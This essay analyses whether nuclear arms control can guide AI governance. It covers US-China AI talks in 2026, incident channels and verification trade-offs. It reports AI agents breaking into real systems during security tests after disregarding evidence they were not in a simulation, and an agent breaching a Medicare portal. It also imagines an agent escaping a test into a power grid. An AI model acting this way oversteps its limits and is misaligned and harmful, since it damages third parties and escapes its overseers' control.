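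In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) thinks that future conferences should not focus on regional disputes, because the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each broke down over one. That might help members agree on a document, but their disagreements go beyond Iran. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found members divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear technology, the three parts of the bargain they made in 1968.

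## How far does the nuclear precedent carry over to AI?

The nuclear treaties are weakening, but many people still use them as a model for AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the US commission that regulates nuclear power plants. Others use nuclear history to argue for developing AI faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons (2026) collects these examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and argues that the nuclear comparison, now the dominant one, is misdirecting AI policy.

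### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for publications in English, then checking their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded any that did not engage much with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations.

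The studies cover four problems: how societies first try to control a transformative technology, how rival states manage the security risks, what international institutions and agreements could do, and how a government can regulate safety at home. On the first, Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind, leaving little time for it. Studies of domestic regulation often borrow from the regulation of nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that certain risks are below a set threshold.

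Hatz concludes that nuclear history can be instructive even where the technologies differ. It provides warnings, as well as concepts such as deterrence, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because serious people once discussed similar ones. Most studies that consider an "IAEA for AI" stress that nobody could simply copy the agency, and working out why is itself useful.

Her selection rules favor this conclusion because critics who think the comparison is useless have little reason to study a nuclear case in depth, and so are less likely to be in the sample. The review shows that scholars have found uses for nuclear history, but it can't show that their lessons are correct. Some of the scholars warn that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can tell how much of its outcome was luck.

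### Eight differences

The table compares nuclear weapons during the Cold War with frontier AI today.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A weapon, with a separate civilian use in power plants | A general technology with civilian and military uses | Harder |
| Owner | States | Private companies | Mostly harder |
| Visibility | Silos, submarines and test explosions | Large data centers, but models that nobody can see | Harder |
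| Speed of change | Years for a new missile | Months for a new model | Harder |
| Number of actors | Two superpowers and a few smaller powers | Two leading countries and perhaps a dozen companies, plus anyone who downloads open weights | Easier at the frontier, harder behind it |
| Economic value of what states give up | Almost none | Large and growing | Harder |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad after Hiroshima | Little | Harder |
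| A level that is enough | A force that can survive an attack and retaliate | None known | Harder |

Inspectors can often tell peaceful nuclear material from weapons material by measuring it. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. That might help control AI weapons, but a civilian model that is good at hacking would be dangerous on any hardware.

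Because AI companies are privately owned, a few executives make decisions that could affect millions of people. Gibbons compares these executives to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The harm from releasing an AI model is less direct, because it depends on what other people do with the model. Private ownership also complicates diplomacy, because a government has to control its companies before it can promise anything to a rival. One advantage of private ownership is that AI researchers can quit and speak in public much more freely than weapons designers could.

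The speed of AI development is a serious problem for any treaty with technical limits. The SALT I talks took 30 months. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, as scaling01 estimates, it would grow about 180-fold in that time. A limit that seemed sensible when negotiations began could be irrelevant by the time the treaty was signed. The superpowers had a milder version of this problem and set up a standing commission in 1972 to handle questions about their treaties. An AI agreement would need a similar body that could revise the limits quickly.

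The small number of actors is the only difference from the nuclear case that clearly helps regulation, at least for now. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI development, although open-weight models spread similar abilities to everyone else within months.

Limits on AI would also cost more than limits on missiles, because missiles earned no money. Even civilian nuclear power provides only about 4% of the world's primary energy, according to Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. AI, by contrast, could be useful in almost every industry. However, a cap on models more powerful than today's would leave existing products on sale, so governments would give up expected profits, not current ones. Expected profits are easier to give up before companies have built data centers and hired people to earn them.

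Agreement about the danger is harder to reach for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could escape human control. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish institute FIIA, suggests building moral pressure against dangerous AI development, much as the NPT reinforced a taboo on nuclear weapons. But a taboo only works if people can recognize the forbidden act, and a risky training run looks like any other. Nor is agreement about the danger enough to produce a treaty quickly, since the superpowers didn't sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty until 18 years after Hiroshima.

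The most difficult difference to overcome may be that no level of AI capability counts as enough. American intelligence estimated in 1962 that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans, a third of the population. More American missiles could do little about that. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI's strategic value rises continuously with performance, while even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position. This makes an agreement harder because a state always has a reason to want a slightly better model. But if the value rises gradually, a rival that cheats a little also gains only a little, and the honest side has time to respond. This would not hold if one leap to superintelligence would decide the race.

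### Kissinger and Allison's adapted lessons

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, and the political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known case for learning from arms control in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They accept that AI differs from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembles them, citing private ownership, the difficulty of counting something digital, and speed. But they think one lesson still applies, which is that deadly rivals can find "islands of shared interests."

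Their examples include keeping weapons away from terrorists and rogue officers. American engineers invented permissive action links, electronic locks that stop a warhead from working without the right code. A bomb stolen from either the United States or the Soviet Union could have threatened both countries, so each government had reason to tell the other how it kept its weapons secure. Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from criminals. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, adds that sharing a complex safety technology requires far more trust than sharing a simple one, because each side may expose its secrets. That could be a problem for AI, where a method for controlling a model may reveal how its developer built it.

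Kissinger and Allison reject calls to pause or abolish AI, comparing them to the failed schemes for international control of the atom. They claim that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. That claim is a little too strong, because Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969 without knowing what the Soviet Union was doing, and both superpowers gave up nationwide missile defenses in 1972. But the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and few people thought the missile defenses would work. Nobody has shown the United States or China a comparable substitute for frontier AI.

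Their recommendations were modest: a private conversation between the American and Chinese presidents, an advisory group of scientists from both countries, and national safety rules followed by an international framework. They wanted restraints in place before AI became part of each country's security structure, and warned that some experts expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years, three of which have now passed.

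### Would a rival accept second place?

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the research institute RAND draw a harsher lesson, Hatz reports. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American nuclear dominance, and that a country will see any plan that locks in its rival's lead as unfair. The NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would be.

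American proposals that combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls have this weakness. China would have to agree to stay behind and trust the United States not to use its lead. The nuclear record does not rule out such a deal, since the weaker parties to the test ban and the NPT accepted an inferior position in return for other benefits. But China is only months behind in AI, so it would presumably demand a lot in return.

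Ferguson argues that China should negotiate while it is behind, because it is vulnerable to a preemptive American attack, including a cyberattack. The Soviet Union waited until it had caught up before it discussed limits on its strategic forces. He compares the current period to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. That comparison weakens his argument, because the Soviet Union was at its most vulnerable in those years and chose to build a bomb instead of accepting limits. Ferguson himself fears that China might respond to its weakness by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it TSMC's chip factories.

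### A race without a doctrine

Ferguson complains more broadly that AI has nobody like the young Kissinger, whose 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* identified the central weakness of American strategy. Threatening all-out nuclear war over every dispute was not credible, because carrying out the threat would have been suicidal. Kissinger's answer, limited nuclear war, was controversial, but strategists now had a defined problem to argue about. Over the next decade they worked out what a country needed to deter an attack, which gave negotiators a reason to leave some forces alone and limit others.

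Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name that deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction. They reason that if one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage its data centers, and that this threat could deter every state from trying.

The idea is less reassuring than nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but here a government would have to discover a rival's project, judge how close it was to success, and attack before it finished. It might be wrong about any of this. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that cyberattacks and sabotage can remain covert, which makes them hard to deter by threatening punishment. Two nuclear powers could end up attacking each other's data centers without agreeing on who started it.

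### Models other than the bomb

Some critics would abandon the nuclear model. An AI Frontiers article argues that the model depends on controlling a scarce material, and that AI has no real equivalent of enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers get around the controls and developers find ways to do more with fewer chips. The article favors modeling AI governance on the organizations that set standards for civil aviation and telecommunications, and on treaties such as the Law of the Sea.

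These are good models for making ordinary AI products safe, but they don't address the race between rival states. Airlines have to meet common safety rules to fly abroad, and no country expects to dominate the world by breaking them. The article also understates how much chip controls achieve. The controls are widely evaded, but China has received only about a tenth of the AI computing power added since 2022.

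*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) argues against using the Washington–Moscow hotline as a template for managing AI risk. A handful of states hold nuclear arsenals, in known places and under a chain of command, but most AI risk isn't contained this way. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among many models, Chinese models went from a small share of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. A call between two leaders can't stop someone from misusing a model that is already available around the world, so Yang prefers an early-warning system.

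Disease reporting shows how an international system for reporting AI incidents might work. In 2003 China hid the scale of the SARS epidemic for months. Two years later governments revised the International Health Regulations, which now require a state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might threaten other countries. An AI version could have helped Australia in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. Disease reporting is weak because it relies on states to disclose news that embarrasses them. A similar system for AI would also set no limits on development, so it would complement arms control rather than replace it.

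In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) matches the governance model to the type of AI. Nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Low-risk AI could have light rules like those of the internet. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests looking at genetic engineering, where scientists voluntarily paused some experiments in 1974 and then drew up safety guidelines.

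By these criteria, an AI capability can change category within months. The first company to train a model that can break into computer systems needs a huge data center, which a nuclear-style rule might cover. Once someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and there is little left to inspect. A nuclear-style agreement could therefore control the most dangerous models only if it also covered the publication of their weights or slowed frontier development enough for defenses to catch up.

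### Does AI need its own Cuban Missile Crisis?

*How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kennedy, 2026) notes that many people were drawing that parallel in September. Several possible warnings had come that summer. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

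The warnings did affect politics. Amodei called for a slower pace, and worry about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments then agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg.

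It is hard to say how much of this came from the incidents themselves. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) dates the breakthrough in public attention to the week when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post had 170 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Coxon's accusation seems to have moved the public more than the break-ins did, although the break-ins may have made him easier to believe.

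None of this persuaded either government to slow down. On the last morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" where it was, and Yang comments that Trump got his wish. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) similarly thought, in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, that the two countries were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to discuss.

The incidents were less frightening than the Cuban missile crisis because they did little damage and neither president had to fear for his country's survival. They also involved American companies, so Chinese leaders could see them as proof of American carelessness. Smith argues that China still needs to be properly scared. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both came close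 to losing control of the same crisis.

*Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's security research center CISAC, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, and that equating it with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. If the harm builds up gradually, leaders may never face a single crisis that forces them to decide.

Waiting for a disaster is also a poor plan because the first one may be irreversible. Governments could learn from the Cuban missile crisis only because it didn't end in nuclear war, which was partly luck. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious AI event has an 80% chance of being a near miss and a 20% chance of doing permanent damage. Governments that act after the first event have a 20% chance of being too late. If they wait for three events, the chance that at least one does permanent damage is about 49%. Nobody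 knows the real odds, but the total risk grows with each warning that governments ignore.

A disaster might not produce good policy even if the world recovered from it. In *AIpocalypse Now*, published in September, Ferguson (2026) predicted AI-enabled terrorism, pandemics and financial crises, but he called the sudden enthusiasm for pacing "nonrational" and distrusted it because nearly everyone agreed. Sudden alarm can also fade before governments agree on anything. GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology* finds that radical schemes for controlling nuclear technology could win broad support after 1944, but all had failed by 1951. A crisis is more useful when a draft agreement already exists, as one did in 1962.

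*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, calls on governments, companies and experts to shape the technology before today's choices limit later ones. One precedent for acting that early is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either superpower had stationed any there. The superpowers could agree to this easily because missiles on the ground did the job better, but rivals today want frontier AI far more than the superpowers wanted bombs in orbit. An early AI agreement would therefore have the best chance if it banned something that no laboratory can do yet and that rival governments fear, such as letting AI improve itself without human control.

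## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, promised a dialogue on AI, and announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Bessent also reported an understanding about the role of humans in military decisions, but neither government has put it in writing. The two countries have not agreed to ban or limit anything an AI laboratory might build.

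### Human control over nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated AI mainly as a security problem, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Chinese officials seemed to value the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had done.

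In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The White House published this statement, and the official Chinese summary included the same point. China had not made such a promise before.

Biden and Xi's commitment to human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, saying it would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Under Biden and Xi's wording, AI could still interpret radar signals, estimate what an enemy was about to do and draw up a list of targets, as long as a person gave the order.

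The two governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the decision on May 19, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn.

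### The September summit

American officials proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. They did so on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of the two countries' trade consultations, which may explain why Bessent, the treasury secretary, was handling a security question.

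Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25 ended without a formal AI agreement. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Each government published its own list of results, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

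| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
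| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |
| Human control | Not part of the announcement | Not on the list, but in China's separate account of the leaders' meeting |

The two texts match so closely that officials must have worked on them together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence," and the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Although the White House seems to mean the same technology, an official who took the American term literally might conclude that a break-in by one of today's models did not count as an incident.

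Only China's account of the meeting says that AI "must be kept under human control." It also says the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse. The statement on human control resembles the one from 2024 but covers all AI instead of nuclear weapons, and it does not explain what control would require of a developer or an army.

Berkowitz and Stan (2026) note in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that neither government defined what counts as an incident. They may find it hard to agree on a definition. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing regards AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore treat a chatbot that spread criticism of the Party as an incident, while Washington might consider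 it free speech.

The AI dialogue is seventh of the eight results on the Chinese list. According to a note after the list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible," which may matter more in a crisis than the AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

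### Guardrails in Shenzhen

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to lead the two countries to share methods for testing AI models and create a direct way to report serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. A week later, China had published no such agenda, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

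Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control." The account does not report that Trump agreed.

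Trump described the result differently. He claimed that the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He gave no details, and neither country can keep or break guardrails whose content is unknown. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining the term.

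Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions," and later in the interview spoke of launching a "major military operation," AsiaOne reported.

These versions would have very different effects. A rule about any military decision would cover a single drone choosing a target or a ship's defenses shooting down a missile. A rule about major operations would let machines make both decisions, provided a person had approved the campaign. Bessent also didn't explain what it means to be involved. The term could cover both an officer who reviews each target and a general who switches the system on and leaves it unsupervised.

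Voice of America found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A spoken promise can still be useful. The United States kept its unwritten 1962 promise to remove its missiles from Turkey, and Moscow could see that they were gone. But China can't see whether a human approved an American strike. If it accused Washington of breaking the understanding, it would also have trouble showing what Washington had promised.

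### Has the dialogue met?

As of November 17, the two governments had not announced a date for the November exchange. Officials do not appear to have held a separate meeting by early December, though the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Neither government has said that the incident channel is working. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what would justify an alert, or what the other side should do after receiving one.

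The Washington–Moscow hotline opened in 1963, 71 days after the two governments signed an agreement on exactly what they would build. The White House announced the AI channel on September 25, and 71 days had passed by December 5, but the channel still has no published design. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle the design in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

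### Lessons from incidents at sea

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement. She thinks they should be judged by whether they reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Both governments have said that this risk is real. China warned in a 2021 paper on military AI that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation."

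Her distinction is a reply to critics who dismiss the measures for not slowing the race. The hotline didn't slow the arms race either. But some Cold War measures of this kind required more of the superpowers than the AI channel does.

The closest nuclear precedent for the AI channel is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also promised to give notice before testing missiles that would fly beyond their own territory toward the other country. Their negotiators had an easier task than today's, because a nuclear weapons accident is much easier to define than an AI incident.

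The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 went further by setting rules of conduct for captains and pilots. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing, crowding and threatening each other for years. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

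Under the agreement, ships watching the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, though it set no fixed distance. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at their bridges. They had to signal their intentions and give notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships on either side, and both kept spying on each other at sea.

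The agreement worked fairly well. Serious incidents became less common, and the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other diplomacy had stopped. But it did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail so close to the Soviet coast.

Two features made the agreement useful. A captain could see whether the other ship had broken a rule, so nobody needed to guess at intentions or inspect anything. The officers who had to follow the rules also met to discuss them. The AI channel so far has neither feature. A comparable agreement might forbid laboratories from testing hacking agents on internet-connected computers and require their engineers to meet once a year. Outsiders couldn't see whether a laboratory was following the testing rule, although an agent found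 in a foreign network would be good evidence that someone had broken it.

Supporters of the AI channel more often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026) discusses them in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* as a model that the American and Chinese presidents could follow if they avoid its limitations. The centers are open day and night, but they mostly carry routine notices, such as those about missile launches and treaty data, and leave crises to leaders and the hotline. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Because staff send several messages a day, they know that the line works and that someone will read what they send.

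China's record with hotlines is a reason for caution. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. China canceled military talks in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China's defense minister declined a call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to treat communication as a reward for good relations, while Washington most wants to talk when relations are bad. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that the two governments get into the habit of talking before they need to.

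### Chips and global rules

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterward that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition," and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

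The United States can restrict chip exports to China and still hold talks with it on AI safety. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline while both were building missiles, and a country can warn a rival about an accident without selling it chips. But talks about testing methods require engineers to share technical details, and Chinese officials may see little reason to help a government that is trying to hold their industry back. China could also suspend the talks in response to the next round of export controls, as it suspended other talks over Taiwan.

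Trump's opposition to international rules limits what the dialogue could become. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and Bloomberg quoted him saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation." His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Stan reports that Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control."

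Kratsios's objection would rule out an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but not a bilateral agreement that the United States and China administer themselves, like SALT I, which had no international inspectors. Xi risks little by calling for human control as long as Trump refuses to discuss rules, so his calls don't show what China would accept if Washington made an offer.

### The wider forums

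Most other governments have to discuss military AI in forums where the United States and China can block or ignore the result. Since 2017, a group of government experts has met in Geneva, under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons, to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. The treaty's members asked the group to settle the elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026, but left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Even if the group settled the elements, states would still have to negotiate the agreement itself.

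In the Geneva talks, the United States has preferred voluntary principles, while China has supported banning fully autonomous weapons. But in 2018 China defined these weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped once started and could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has moved faster because its documents are not binding, but support from the major powers has fallen. The United States and China backed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the document, and the United States and China did not.

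Britain's proposed Manchester Compact deals with civilian developers, so it is less likely to conflict with military secrecy. It would go through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus, and the United States has already asked it not to govern AI. Burnham may have to choose between a text weak enough for Trump to accept and one that only some members sign. Prompt reporting of incidents is the part most likely to survive, because the United States has itself proposed that to China.

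### What each measure would do in an incident

If an American naval drone and a Chinese patrol ship collided near Taiwan, sailors and their commanders would be dealing with the collision, so the AI channel would be the wrong place to start. The two militaries have had voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014, and the planned memorandum on crisis communication could help if officers answered the phone. Bessent's understanding might help a little, because China would have less reason to treat the collision as an opening attack if it believed that no American machine could start a major operation by itself.

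The 2024 statement would matter if a warning system gave a false alarm of a missile attack. This happened in 1983, when Soviet satellites signaled the launch of five American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He had time to doubt it and knew something about how the system could fail.

A person without enough time or an independent source of information may approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot missile battery had about a minute to respond when their system mistook a British jet for an incoming missile. They fired and killed both airmen. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation while humans remain formally in charge. A promise of human control helps protect against a machine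 acting alone, but to protect against bad advice, the two governments would also have to promise their leaders more time or a source of information that doesn't depend on the same AI.

Criminals might instead use a downloaded Chinese model to shut down American hospitals. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, but Beijing would probably learn of this attack from the news, and the developer could not withdraw the weights. The channel would not help the hospitals in the first few hours, but Washington could use it to ask for help finding weaknesses in the model. The channel may be easiest to use in cases like this because both countries have an interest in stopping such attacks.

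The channel would be most useful if an American laboratory's AI agent escaped from a test and entered the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident, identify the agent and explain how to shut it out. Without that message, Chinese leaders might assume the intrusion was deliberate. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that an AI system interfering with nuclear command networks could leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival was responsible.

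The US government can send a warning only if the laboratory has noticed the escape and reported it to the government. Australia did not hear of the breach of its Medicare portal for about three months, and a delay that long would make the channel useless in a crisis. The United States would first need to require its own developers to report such escapes within hours, which it could do without China's help.

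China would then have to believe the message, even though a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same one. Christopher LaRoche, whose argument EconoTimes summarizes, worries that the two sides have no shared criteria for giving notice or responding, so a technical failure could look like an attack. Washington could make its account more credible by handing over details that an attacker would want to hide, such as the addresses of the agent's servers. A history of accurate warnings about small incidents would also help. But Chinese investigators would need to see the laboratory's records to confirm that the agent had escaped rather than been sent.

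## Could each side check that the other keeps an AI agreement?

A limit on AI development would require far more access than opening one laboratory's records after an accident. Each government would have to let its rival monitor some of its most valuable industrial sites for years. Whether governments could accept that depends on how much the rival needs to see and what else it would learn.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

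*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states so rarely limit their arms, because a state can always prove its good behavior by letting the other side in. States often refuse because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes less safe. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions.

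Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, although Coe and Vaynman argue that it was not hiding weapons. Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. This left other governments unsure whether Iraq had given up its weapons programs, and their doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not rely on arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count.

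Coe and Vaynman's model shows how good monitoring has to be. In simplified form, leaving out the discount for time, a state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival spots a program that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for keeping the agreement, and k is the cost of the program. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if the rival catches it. The cheater loses S either way, because success and discovery both end the agreement.

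Suppose λ is 20%, S is 5 and k is 1. If G is 20, the agreement holds as long as the rival has at least a 50% chance of spotting the program. The required chance rises to 75% if G is 25 and 100% if G is 30. Above 30, no monitoring is good enough. People who expect the first superintelligence to settle the contest for good must put G very high, so even excellent inspections may not satisfy them unless they also value restraint highly.

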